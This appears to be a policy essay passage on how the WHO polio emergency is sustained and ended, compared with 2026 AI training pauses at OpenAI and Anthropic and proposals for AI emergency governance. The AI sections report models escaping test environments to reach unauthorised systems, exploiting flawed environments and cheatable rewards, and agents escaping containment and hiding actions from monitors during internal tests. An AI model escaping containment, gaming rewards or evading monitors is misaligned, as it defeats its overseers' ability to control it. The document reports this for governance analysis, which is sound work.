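The committee reviews the emergency by video conference and has repeatedly reached the same conclusions. Eight of its nine members and its one adviser attended the meeting on 14 January 2026. After hearing from affected countries, they unanimously agreed that polio was still an international emergency but not a pandemic emergency. Attendance and conclusions were the same the previous October, at the first meeting under the amended Regulations, according to WHO's *Statement of the Forty-Third Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee*. In May the committee again agreed unanimously that the emergency should continue and found no pandemic emergency, according to The Kabul Tribune's *WHO Extends Global Polio Emergency as Afghanistan and Pakistan Remain Endemic*.

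The January statement gives no separate reasons for rejecting the higher level, but a likely one is that a few hundred cases of paralysis a year do not come close to overwhelming health systems.

Because of the three-month limit on temporary recommendations, the Director-General needs to renew them promptly after each meeting. He has often been late.

| Meeting | Held | Recommendations renewed from | Days from meeting to renewal | Days since the last set lapsed |
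|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43rd | 1 October 2025 | 10 November 2025 | 40 | at least 12 |
| 44th | 14 January 2026 | 1 March 2026 | 46 | 19 |
| 45th | 14 May 2026 | 21 August 2026 | 99 | 81 |
| 46th | 30 September 2026 | 13 November 2026 at the latest | 44 at most | none |

The 19-day figure is the most certain, because both dates appear in WHO's own statements. The renewal of 10 November 2025 expired on 10 February 2026, and the next began on 1 March. The 12-day figure assumes that the previous renewal took effect by 29 July 2025, when WHO's *Statement of the 42nd meeting of Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2025) was already public. The last row assumes that the renewal after the September meeting was in force when WHO published its statement on 13 November.

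The 81-day figure depends on a newspaper's date for the renewal. Daily Pakistan's *Pakistan faces WHO's Fresh Travel Restrictions over Polio Threat* (2026) reported that the measures ran from 21 August, whereas the Global Polio Eradication Initiative gives May 2026. The newspaper's date fits better with WHO's publication of the statement on 25 August, since WHO published the January statement three days after the renewal it announced. If the renewal did take effect in May, it ran out in August, and the gap probably fell between then and the autumn renewal. Either way, the recommendations seem to have lapsed for about two to three months in 2026.

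The committee has also met less often over time, about every 3.1 months between the declaration and its 30th meeting in November 2021, and about every 3.7 months from then until September 2026. If each renewal follows a meeting and lasts at most three months, at least one must have expired before the next began.

The lapses do not close the emergency, but a country that stopped an unvaccinated traveller at the airport in July 2026 may have been enforcing advice that had expired. Governments probably carried on as before. The gap is unlikely to have caused the rise in Afghan cases that summer, since Afghanistan's limits on vaccination are a much better explanation. But a safeguard meant to make WHO reconsider every three months does little good if nobody notices when it fails.

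### Eleven years past the second Assembly

The recommendations have also continued past the second-Assembly limit, which the Director-General cannot extend. That limit was reached in May 2015, and eleven more Assemblies had met by May 2026.

One defence is to count every renewal as a new set of recommendations, which would also excuse the late COVID-19 recommendations. WHO's wording on polio makes this harder to argue, because WHO reports that the Director-General "extended" the recommendations, and an extended set is normally the same set. But the late renewals support the defence. Recommendations that expired on 10 February 2026 no longer existed on 1 March, so Tedros could not strictly have extended them that day. A lawyer defending WHO could argue that he issued new ones with much the same content.

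The other defence relies on what governments have done. Treaty lawyers give some weight to how the parties behave after a text takes effect, and for eleven years countries have briefed the committee and reported on their traveller vaccination without stopping the extensions. When the Assembly amended the Regulations in 2024, it kept the time limit, although the polio recommendations were already nine years past it. Governments that objected to the extensions could have said so then. But silence is weak evidence of agreement, and few health ministers would want to question polio vaccination on a technicality.

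The first defence fits the text better, but the second is a franker account of what has happened. The limit presumably exists so that a long emergency passes from the Director-General to a more permanent arrangement that governments have looked at. For polio, that would have meant standing recommendations in 2015, which the Assembly would have had to consider.

### From "no longer extraordinary" to zero

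For most diseases, "no longer extraordinary" means that countries can manage the remaining cases, as they could with Ebola in West Africa in 2016. The goal for polio is eradication, so managing the remaining cases is not enough. If the virus survives anywhere, it can return to any country where children have missed their vaccines, so a few dozen cases in two countries mean the goal has not been met.

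The committee has kept the emergency open even when there were very few cases. According to WHO's *Statement of the Twenty-Sixth Polio IHR Emergency Committee*, in October 2020 Tedros's deputy congratulated those who had eliminated wild virus from WHO's African region, but the emergency continued. A year later, WHO's *Statement of the Thirtieth Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2021) reported no new wild case since January. The emergency continued, although wild polio had paralysed nobody for nine months and was no longer extraordinary on any ordinary reading of the word.

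The committee was right to worry, as Afghanistan and Pakistan reported 99 wild cases in 2024. The table shows what has happened since. The Afghan figures come from ABC Color's *Los talibanes vacunan a 12,8 millones de niños contra la polio* (2026), which cites WHO's regional bulletin, and the latest Pakistani figure comes from Arab News' *Pakistan reports ninth polio case of 2026 as vaccination drive continues* (2026).

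| Wild poliovirus | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases in Afghanistan | 25 | 21 | 42 (to 25 October) |
| Cases in Pakistan | 74 | 31 | 9 (to 5 November) |
| Both countries | 99 | 52 | 51 |
| Positive environmental samples | 741 | 747 | 204 (to the September meeting) |

The number of cases reported to the committee depends heavily on when in the year it meets. The statement from its May 2026 meeting listed four wild cases so far that year. By the September meeting there were 29, and by early November there were 51, almost as many as in the whole of 2025. Polio spreads least between about December and May, so a low count at a spring meeting is weak evidence that the emergency is nearly over.

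Late testing also distorts the case counts. In January the committee had a count of 40 wild polio cases for 2025, nine of them in Afghanistan. Afghanistan's border with Pakistan had been closed since October, which stopped Afghan samples from reaching the reference laboratory in Islamabad. The Afghan count for 2025 has since risen to 21, so the apparent fall in total cases from 2024 is now 47% rather than 60%. The committee had warned that this might happen and did not treat the decline as settled.

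Positive environmental samples, mostly sewage, have fallen much more sharply than cases. Pakistan supplied about 90% of the positive samples in the January count, so the fall mainly reflects improvement there. It is weak evidence about Afghanistan, where sampling finds less virus and cases have doubled.

The low rate of paralysis makes zero hard to confirm. If each infection has a one in 200 chance of causing paralysis, the probability that *n* infections produce no case at all is:

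(199/200)^n

The chance of missing the virus is about 37% for 200 infections and still about 5% for 600. The real chance is higher where many children have had some vaccine, because vaccinated children can pass on the virus but rarely become paralysed. Karachi had no wild cases in 2025, yet its sewage kept testing positive. An audit there concluded that vaccinators were missing more children than the programme's data showed, enough to explain why the virus persisted.

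Ending the emergency depends on reaching zero polio transmission, and WHO and its partners have repeatedly pushed back the date for doing so. In January 2023 they aimed to eradicate wild virus and stop type 2 vaccine-derived outbreaks by the end of that year, according to WHO's *Statement of the thirty-fourth Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2023). By July 2024 the target dates for certifying success were 2026 for wild virus and 2028 for vaccine-derived type 2 (WHO's *Statement of the Thirty-ninth Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2024)). Four months later WHO's *Statement of the fortieth meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2024) gave 2027 and 2029. The current plan is to interrupt wild transmission in 2026, but that now looks out of reach.

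### The strains that came from the vaccine

The oral polio vaccine contains live, weakened virus, which vaccinated children excrete. The virus dies out where most children are immune, but where many are not, it can pass from child to child for months and regain the power to paralyse. Such strains caused 463 cases of paralysis in 2024 and 202 in 2025, far more than the wild virus.

The emergency began over wild poliovirus, but by 2026 Tedros's determinations also covered vaccine-derived strains, which made the event much larger and harder to end. Wild virus is endemic in only two countries, whereas 27 countries detected vaccine-derived virus through cases or sampling in 2025, down from 38 the year before. Nigeria had 53 of the 2025 type 2 cases, Ethiopia 40 and Yemen 30. Somalia's outbreak dates from 2017, and Yemen's has paralysed 452 children since 2021, according to allAfrica's *Countries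 in the Horn of Africa and Yemen Recommit* (2026). In northern Yemen, more than 4.5 million children under five live in areas that have had no proper vaccination response.

These outbreaks are partly a result of the eradication of wild type 2 poliovirus. Experts declared it eradicated in 2015, and countries stopped using the type 2 oral vaccine in 2016 because by then it could only cause harm. Children born since have much weaker intestinal immunity to type 2, so strains that were still circulating or that emerged later could infect more children.

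The main vaccine used against these outbreaks, a newer type 2 oral vaccine, can also start new ones. It is much more genetically stable than the older version, and more than 80% of affected countries have stopped their outbreaks with three or fewer campaigns using it. Health workers had given more than 2 billion doses by the end of 2025, and investigators had linked 42 new vaccine-derived strains to it, less than one for every 47 million doses. The rate is low, but 12 of the 13 new strains detected in 2025 came from this vaccine, so a programme that has to reach zero is still adding strains. The risk is higher where campaigns are poor or more than four weeks apart, as they are in many of the places that most need them.

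### The case for keeping it open

The main argument for keeping the emergency open is that polio still meets the definition. It easily meets two of the three conditions. The virus still crosses borders. It reached Hamburg in 2025, and genetic analysis found at least eight importations of vaccine-derived strains between January and September of that year. Stopping it also clearly requires international coordination, because Afghanistan and Pakistan are what the committee calls "a single epidemiological bloc", and neither can eliminate the virus alone.

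After twelve years, the condition that most needs defending is the first, that the event must be extraordinary. The January statement supports its conclusion with a long list of reasons why polio might spread, but gives no reason why the situation is extraordinary. The best defence is that polio is extraordinary because the world is so close to eradicating it, and losing ground now would waste decades of work. That argument has some force, but it gets stronger as cases fall, so it would make the emergency hardest to end just before polio was eradicated.

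Supporters also see the status as leverage over governments. The committee praised the direct involvement of Pakistan's prime minister, and cases there have fallen from 74 to nine in two years. It is unclear whether the emergency contributed, since Pakistan has strong reasons of its own to want rid of the disease. The recommendations do affect travel advice abroad, and TravelHealthPro warns British travellers that a change in a country's status may change the vaccination advice for visitors.

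Afghanistan, the worst-affected country, is the clearest example of how little influence the emergency status has. The most important obstacle there is the Taliban's suspension of house-to-house vaccination since the autumn of 2024, which means parents must take children to mosques and other fixed sites. The committee has met seven times since then and has urged a return to house-to-house vaccination, without success. In November 2026 the authorities launched a campaign to reach almost 13 million children but did not say whether vaccinators could go door to door, according to VOA's *Polio vaccination campaign begins in Afghanistan, as cases surge* (2026). A former UNICEF official told VOA that the suspension was one reason cases had risen, along with malnutrition and the small number of women vaccinators.

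The argument that the emergency helps raise money has the same problem. The eradication programme was almost 30% short of funds in both October 2025 and January 2026, while the emergency was in force. It is so short of money that it can no longer pay for preventive campaigns against types 1 and 3 in countries where those types are not circulating, although vaccine-derived outbreaks of both increased in 2025. Supporters can plausibly reply that the shortfall would be bigger without the emergency, but nobody can test this without ending the emergency.

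The most convincing argument for keeping the emergency open is the risk of resurgence, because one has already happened. In November 2021 wild cases seemed to have stopped, and the Director-General could have ended the emergency, but three years later there were 99 cases. The emergency was open throughout and did not prevent this rise. It did keep in place a set of rules for travellers and a regular review, which could continue in another form.

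### The case for closing it

The usual objection to a permanent emergency is that governments may stop taking WHO's highest alert seriously if it stays in force for years. Thomas House made this point about COVID-19, and it applies more strongly to polio, which has been an emergency for twelve years, four times as long as COVID-19 was.

The record since 2014 gives little support to the strong version of the claim that the open polio emergency weakens responses to new ones. WHO has declared seven other emergencies in that time. The polio emergency was open during both mpox emergencies, so it cannot explain why donors ignored the first but not the second. Most journalists and finance ministers who react to a new emergency probably do not know that the polio one exists.

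The damage is more likely to be inside the system. A committee that has reached the same conclusion dozens of times has little reason to re-examine the definition, and the late renewals suggest that WHO staff no longer treat the deadline as urgent. Anyone who wants to keep a future emergency open indefinitely can also cite polio as a precedent, including recommendations that ran more than a decade past their legal limit.

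Critics can also point to standing recommendations, which would suit polio. They could last for a year or more, so WHO would no longer have to renew its advice every three months, and they would not have to end by the second World Health Assembly after the emergency was declared. They could include the same advice on vaccinating travellers, because the Regulations let WHO ask for proof of vaccination in either kind of recommendation. Countries already require yellow fever certificates from travellers under a permanent rule in the Regulations, with no emergency in force.

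Supporters of keeping the emergency open have two good arguments against replacing it with standing recommendations. The first is that standing recommendations carry less political weight. That is true, but it is hard to say how much weight the emergency still carries in Kabul or northern Yemen. The second is that a committee that looks at fresh data several times a year would be replaced by one that might meet annually. WHO could easily fix this by asking a technical group to keep updating the lists of infected countries.

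On balance, the case for moving polio to standing recommendations is stronger than its critics acknowledge, but autumn 2026 would be a bad time to do it because Afghan cases are at twice their 2025 level. It would be better to wait for a full year without a wild case or positive sample in either endemic country, provided laboratories were receiving samples from both. A year covers a complete high season, which the ten months to November 2021 did not, and is close to the test WHO already applies to individual countries. Vaccine-derived outbreaks would need to be judged separately, based on whether countries can stop them quickly.

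### What certification would settle

Certification is the formal finding by independent experts that a virus no longer exists in the wild. The Regulations do not mention it, so it has no legal effect on the emergency. The Director-General could end the emergency years before certification if he decided that polio no longer met the definition, or keep it open afterwards.

Waiting for certification would take years. Wild type 3 was certified as eradicated in 2019, seven years after its last known case in 2012. For wild type 1, the rules for listing countries give a rough minimum wait. If the last wild virus anywhere had appeared in a country on 5 November 2026, that country would stay on the infected list until December 2027 and on the watch list until December 2028. WHO can demand more of the two endemic countries because it may need stronger proof that they are finding every case.

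Even then, certification would cover only the wild virus. The emergency also covers vaccine-derived strains, for which WHO's targets are about two years later. Experts certified wild type 2 as eradicated in 2015, but vaccine-derived type 2 still caused 192 of the 202 vaccine-derived cases in 2025. Vaccine-derived type 1 could likewise keep causing cases if countries withdrew the oral vaccine against it soon after certification, without first vaccinating enough children by injection.

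Tedros or his successor could deal with this by splitting the event. Tedros's determinations already list wild and vaccine-derived virus separately, so the Director-General could find that one no longer met the definition while the other still did. WHO did something similar when it ended the Kivu Ebola emergency during an unrelated Ebola outbreak elsewhere in Congo. The wild virus is the more natural part to close first, since it has a clear endpoint and fewer countries to check. WHO would then have to justify the vaccine-derived part as an extraordinary event on its own, which might be difficult after years of outbreaks in the same places.

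## Who ends AI pauses and emergency measures now

The companies that paused AI work in 2026 decided for themselves when to resume it. They had no equivalent of WHO's Emergency Committee and no legal definition of when the danger had passed. Most of these pauses lasted between eleven days and several weeks, while the polio emergency has lasted twelve years. Outsiders learned of some pauses only after work had restarted.

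The two companies were OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Most of their pauses affected reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training in which a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks. They usually paused after a model got out of a test or training environment and reached systems it had no permission to use.

| What the company paused | How long | Condition for resuming, stated in advance | Outside check before resuming |
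|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: RL training of models meant for release | Two weeks, summer | None published | None announced |
| OpenAI: its largest planned RL run | Until 28 August | "More evidence of alignment" | None announced |
| Anthropic: outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | Several weeks, summer | None published | Review planned but not finished |
| Anthropic: higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks, some longer | None published for most | Review planned but not finished |
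| OpenAI: training of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | Confidence in added safeguards | None announced |
| Anthropic: first training stage of its next main model | At least six weeks from November | Satisfactory progress on safety by January | Outside evaluator in place, role in the decision unclear |

### OpenAI's summer pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI said that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. The company said it would slow work on Astra until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A White House official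 said the company had informed the administration voluntarily.

OpenAI lifted its restrictions one at a time. Right after the Hugging Face incident, it stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. Staff then reviewed each workload to decide which could safely resume. The two-week pause in RL training gave them time to strengthen the training environments and extend monitoring.

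The largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) explained that the company first wanted more evidence of alignment, meaning that its models behave as intended and respond to human oversight. It did not specify how much evidence would be enough, set a date or name an outside judge.

Ten days later OpenAI restarted the run. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which announced the restart on 1 September, gave a somewhat different reason, that new safety and security requirements for the training environment were in place. A secure environment limits the damage a badly behaved model can do, but it is not evidence that the model behaves well.

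OpenAI published some evidence about behaviour in the same announcement. It had built a test, based on the Hugging Face incident, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to attack them in 56% of tests, and Astra did so in none. But the restarted run was for future versions of Astra, and a good result for one version does not guarantee a good result for the next. On 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra over its researchers' safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

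Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the result. OpenAI did not mention the group's advice when it announced the restart.

OpenAI has a stricter rule for stopping work than for restarting it. If its monitoring system raises a top-priority alert, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI could apply the same standard to a restart by saying beforehand what staff must prove, but it had not done so for the August run.

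### Anthropic's paused tests and training environments

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. They happened during tests in another organisation's environment, where someone had mistakenly left internet access open. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models for "several weeks", according to Reuters, and briefly paused its own tests. It also paused the higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models train.

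Anthropic described these pauses publicly in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), dated 31 August, by which time most of the work had resumed. Nobody outside could therefore compare the restart with a condition set beforehand. The company did explain what it had put in place first:

- a detector that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person
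- a search of recent internal test records for escapes
- stronger isolation for high-risk internal tests
- rules for outside testers, who should check before every test that the environment is sealed and have the model try to escape it under close supervision

The search found no case of a model breaking out of Anthropic's own test environments. It did find that models had exploited faulty settings, though without compromising anything outside those environments.

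Most of the training environments had resumed by 31 August, but some first needed a human review and others needed an updated detector that Anthropic had not yet deployed. These conditions are more precise than a general promise to resume when it is safe, because anyone with access to the records could check whether a review had taken place. Their weakness is the quality of the reviews, as Anthropic acknowledged that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed its automated warnings as false alarms and left flawed environments in training for too long.

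An earlier freeze had the clearest conditions for resuming. In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its RL training environments for roughly a month because it was producing environments faster than it could check them. It flagged more than 10% for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating. Each flagged environment had to be fixed and given a new certificate before it could enter another training run.

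That spring Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each team had to meet "strict exit criteria" before returning to its old job, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic did not list the criteria, so outsiders cannot tell how strict they were, but it did set them at the start.

Anthropic planned an independent review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI risks, but resumed most of the work before the review was complete. An outside review would have been useful because Anthropic's own checks had already failed once. In a September assessment of the incidents, the company admitted that its pre-release audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests for this behaviour. A clean audit is weak evidence that a problem is gone if the same kind of audit missed it before, much as low case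 counts are weak evidence that an outbreak is over in a country that has stopped testing.

### The September pause lasted eleven days

On 20 September, a research model in training at OpenAI used a configuration error to gain limited internet access and reach an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported in its headline that OpenAI's kill switch had also failed. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and said it would resume once it was confident it had added enough safeguards.

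OpenAI ended that pause on 1 October, when it resumed RL training and internal use of these models, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company announced this on 23 October, when it published *Securing our frontier model training environment*, so the public could not consider its reasons until training had been running for 22 days.

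OpenAI tested its defences by having teams of its own AI agents try to break out. The agents escaped isolated environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. They also found weaknesses in almost every one of the few services OpenAI had kept connected for purposes such as logging, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI patched the software, tightened its network and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems before resuming training.

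OpenAI published the best evidence behind any of the 2026 restarts, because it looked for failures and reported them. It concluded only that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. A route that takes more effort could still exist, and the agents that searched for one belonged to OpenAI, which wanted to resume.

OpenAI's systems had received some outside scrutiny, but it was not a check on this restart. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported that their pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI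 resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

During the pause, OpenAI proposed a better basis for such decisions. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published on 28 September, argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries. OpenAI called this an aspiration and resumed training three days after publication, while still working on the framework.

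By 18 November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, or from internal use to customers, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The internal advisory group "may" review these decisions, and the board committee may oversee them. An outside reviewer could test a published safety case but would have very little to test if a company only said it was confident.

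OpenAI also replaced the pause with a narrower restriction. It now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and intends to continue until it considers its safeguards adequate. An intermediate step like this is sensible, and the WHO system lacks one, but the restriction has no end date, and OpenAI will again decide when to lift it.

### A delay with a date

Anthropic's next pause, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November, did not follow an incident. The company would delay pretraining its next main model from November to January, by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns general abilities from a huge amount of data. Amodei wanted more time to improve safeguards and alignment, and said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January. Smaller-scale research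 continued, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

The January date improves on the summer pauses because it gives outsiders a time to ask what has changed. It would be more useful if Anthropic also published the progress it expected. The company reported fixing more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, but outsiders can't tell how close it is to finishing without knowing how many remain or how serious those are.

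METR had a more regular role by then, as Anthropic had agreed in October to let it evaluate the company's models and safety practices. That makes an independent opinion possible in January, but Anthropic still makes the decision and has not promised to wait for METR's agreement.

Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses any new frontier model to help build later ones. The wait is meant to slow a cycle in which each model speeds up the creation of a more powerful one. It ends automatically, so there is no argument about who may lift it, but it can expire before anyone has learned whether the model is safe. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026), which attributed the shorter wait to competition and investors' demands for new models. Amodei said Anthropic might lengthen the wait over time.

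Commercial pressure is a good reason to want an outside judge. Anthropic raised about $81 billion in a stock market flotation eleven days before it announced the delay. OpenAI described the cost of its summer safeguards as great, and estimated that monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Customers also object to restrictions. After Anthropic suspended access to its newest models in June, the head of one security company said in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* that access to one of them did not necessarily need restricting yet.

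OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic delayed a model without an incident forcing it to, so the record does not show that the companies simply gave in to this pressure. But a company deciding whether to end its own pause bears all the losses from waiting, while much of the harm from a mistake would fall on others.

### What the proposals say about ending

Companies' written policies imply a test for resuming work. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes commitments to halt development if a dangerous capability emerges before the company has suitable protections, so work can resume when the protections are ready. This test is reasonable, but the company usually decides which protections are suitable and whether they work. It also fits less well when existing protections have failed. OpenAI's September pause began because a model had got past them, so having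 protections could not by itself be the reason to resume.

Amodei now wants legal requirements because he thinks voluntary measures are not enough. His November essay proposed five principles for a US federal law. Companies would assess risks before each new training run, before using a model internally, and before releasing it. Government agencies or licensed independent organisations would test models, and a regulator could ban the release of any that were too dangerous. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with the same access as employees.

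These evaluators could check the repairs before training resumes, which would fill the main gap in OpenAI's October restart. A regulator's ban also needs a way to end. The simplest would be for the developer to change the model, then retake and pass the same tests, but a law would have to settle who pays for retesting, how long the regulator may take and whether the developer can appeal.

Amodei called a general halt "both infeasible and undesirable", but said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. His plan therefore relies mostly on permanent checks and slower development, which do not require anyone to formally declare an emergency over.

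OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, replied within hours by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI system could become. With a flexible limit, no one has to choose one permanent ceiling, but someone has to decide when to raise it, which is much the same decision as ending a pause. Whoever decides would also need an agreed way to measure how far a system exceeds human intelligence.

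Anthropic's August post called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" across the industry, but did not say how a coordinated slowdown would end. That omission matters more for an industry than for a single company, which can pause alone and resume without affecting any agreement. If several companies pause together, the first to resume gains an advantage and gives the others a reason to follow, even if their own safeguards are not ready. Without an agreed test for resuming, applied by someone other than the companies, the least cautious company could in effect end the slowdown for everyone.

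## Which parts of the WHO procedure would suit an AI emergency

An AI emergency would be a period in which a government or an international body imposes exceptional controls on building or using AI because of an acute danger. Under WHO's procedure, someone other than the party under restriction decides when an emergency ends. None of the companies that paused AI work in 2026 let an outside party decide when their pause would end.

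The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a study co-led by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the University of Cambridge, names WHO's Emergency Committee as a model for emergency intervention in AI, such as halting a deployment or suspending an experiment. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) borrows from the Regulations' short list of diseases, including smallpox and SARS, that countries must always report. Its AI version covers a model that helps someone with weapons of mass destruction, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and a developer's loss of control. Each would call for an international response even if nobody had yet been harmed.

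Both proposals are mainly about starting a response. No international AI emergency has yet ended, so how well WHO's rules for ending an emergency would suit AI has to be inferred from the health record.

### Where the comparison with disease breaks down

The COVID-19 committee could see that reported deaths had fallen by about 80% in three months. A dangerous AI capability may produce no comparable figure to track. If six months pass with no reported computer break-ins by AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), the developers may have fixed the problem, or the controls may be holding back agents that would do it again. An agent may also be inside a system undetected.

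Health committees faced similar doubts when countries stopped testing, but they knew roughly how long a quiet period had to last. WHO's 42 days for Ebola are based on the incubation period, which an AI system does not have. Gomez and colleagues add that too few AI incidents have been recorded to show what a normal rate is. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues write in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) that developers' published danger thresholds differ substantially, and that nobody can reliably confirm that a model has crossed one.

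Other AI harms can be counted but never stop. Gomez and colleagues tried their criteria on ten incidents, including psychological harm from chatbots. OpenAI had estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, some 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. The paper calls such harms "standing conditions", with no clear beginning or point of resolution. An emergency declared over one could never end. The proposed remedy comes from financial services, where firms track fraud losses against a baseline and raise the alarm when losses exceed a set tolerance. WHO ended the H1N1 emergency on a similar principle, once the virus was behaving like ordinary flu.

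Immunity also helped to end the COVID-19 emergency, and AI has no close equivalent. A capability stays in the model that has it, and other developers' models usually gain it later. Defences can improve, but people have to install them. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, describes how the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day in May 2017. Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw it exploited in March, but many organisations, including Britain's National Health Service, had not updated their systems. An official deciding whether an AI emergency was over would need to know how many people had installed a fix as well as whether one existed.

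The developers under restriction would hold most of the evidence. Countries also know the most about their own outbreaks and may have reasons to hide them, but a virus leaves traces that others can find. German laboratories, for example, found poliovirus related to an Afghan strain in Hamburg's sewage. But the record of what an AI agent did is mostly on the developer's servers. Gomez and colleagues point out that developers are usually the first to see a danger and have the least incentive to report it, while those who could assess the harm cannot see what caused it.

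The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets a deadline of five days for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches and two days for reporting serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). A regulator could learn from such reports that an emergency had begun, but to judge whether it was over, the regulator would need to inspect the developer's records and run its own tests.

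The person who decides when an AI emergency ends would also have far more at stake than Tedros, who gained little power by keeping an emergency open because governments could ignore his recommendations. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, wants UK officials to be able to compel technology companies to share information and to restrict public access to their AI models in an emergency, according to TIME. Officials with those powers could affect which companies make money and which products people can use. This would give them a motive to prolong the emergency and give companies a motive to lobby, sue or move abroad.

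Reopening an AI emergency after declaring it over may come too late. When Margaret Chan ended the West African Ebola emergency in 2016, she could reasonably say that she would reconvene the committee if necessary, because Ebola outbreaks usually take weeks to grow. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* emphasises that an AI failure could reach crisis level much faster, because AI agents can act with little or no human intervention. Declaring a new emergency also cannot recover model weights that someone has already copied.

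### The case against WHO as a model

The best published argument against copying WHO comes from Wilkinson and colleagues, who compare the responses to the 2007–08 financial crisis, WannaCry and COVID-19. They call COVID-19 "the failure mode that AI crisis governance must avoid". WHO declared an emergency, published plans and issued advice, but it had no means of enforcement and countries acted separately. Governments argued over the origin of the virus and competed for vaccines. An AI emergency could easily have the same problems, with the United States and China each suspecting that the other would use a slowdown to get ahead.

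They say finance did better because central banks and finance ministries already had the authority, the staff and a shared understanding of how the crisis was spreading. They also describe a rule introduced afterwards that automatically puts the most important banks under stricter supervision once they pass a scoring threshold. A regulator with its own inspectors and binding rules looks like a better starting point for AI than a health agency that can only advise.

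Mengesha and colleagues give another reason to doubt that a weak body could cope with an AI emergency. They rated 13 of 65 capabilities a government might need in an AI crisis, such as containing a model or cutting off its computing power. Some scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system required 12 of the 13 at once, so a single gap could make the response fail. The team did the ratings itself, with at most two people judging each item, and treats the results as tentative. But WHO has almost no comparable powers in public health.

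The most damaging objection may be that governments would probably refuse to leave legally binding AI controls to one person with no appeal and almost no duty to explain. This is an inference from the negotiations over the Regulations. Governments let one official open and close health emergencies because so little follows from the decision, and a proposal to make the recommendations binding failed when they negotiated the 2024 amendments. The polio emergency has been open for twelve years with little harm to anyone's freedom, but twelve years of emergency control over AI would be a large transfer of power.

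### The case for borrowing from it

The criticisms apply mostly to how the world responded to COVID-19, and much less to how WHO ended the emergency. By May 2023 the committee had been preparing for 16 months, one named official made the decision on a known date, and outsiders could read the advice and dispute it. WHO has ended seven emergencies this way. Governments did not dispute who had the authority to decide, even when Africa's own health agency disagreed with the timing of the mpox decision.

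An AI emergency would need at least that much agreement. OpenAI restarted training in October 2026 without announcing any outside approval. A regulator with real powers could also follow WHO's rules for reaching a decision by taking outside advice, setting expiry dates and publishing its reasons. It would need these checks more than WHO does.

Wilkinson and colleagues' findings support preparing such rules early. They conclude that crises mostly speed up the use of existing procedures and rarely create new ones, and they recommend drafting agreements that governments could bring into force quickly. Their proposal for emergency powers includes judicial limits and strict transparency. If a draft covered only the start of an emergency, governments would have to argue about ending it while the controls were already in force.

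The table lists seven features, some of which WHO lacks. The last column is inferred from the record of past health emergencies and the differences between disease and AI.

| Feature | Record in health | Use in an AI emergency |
|---|---|---|
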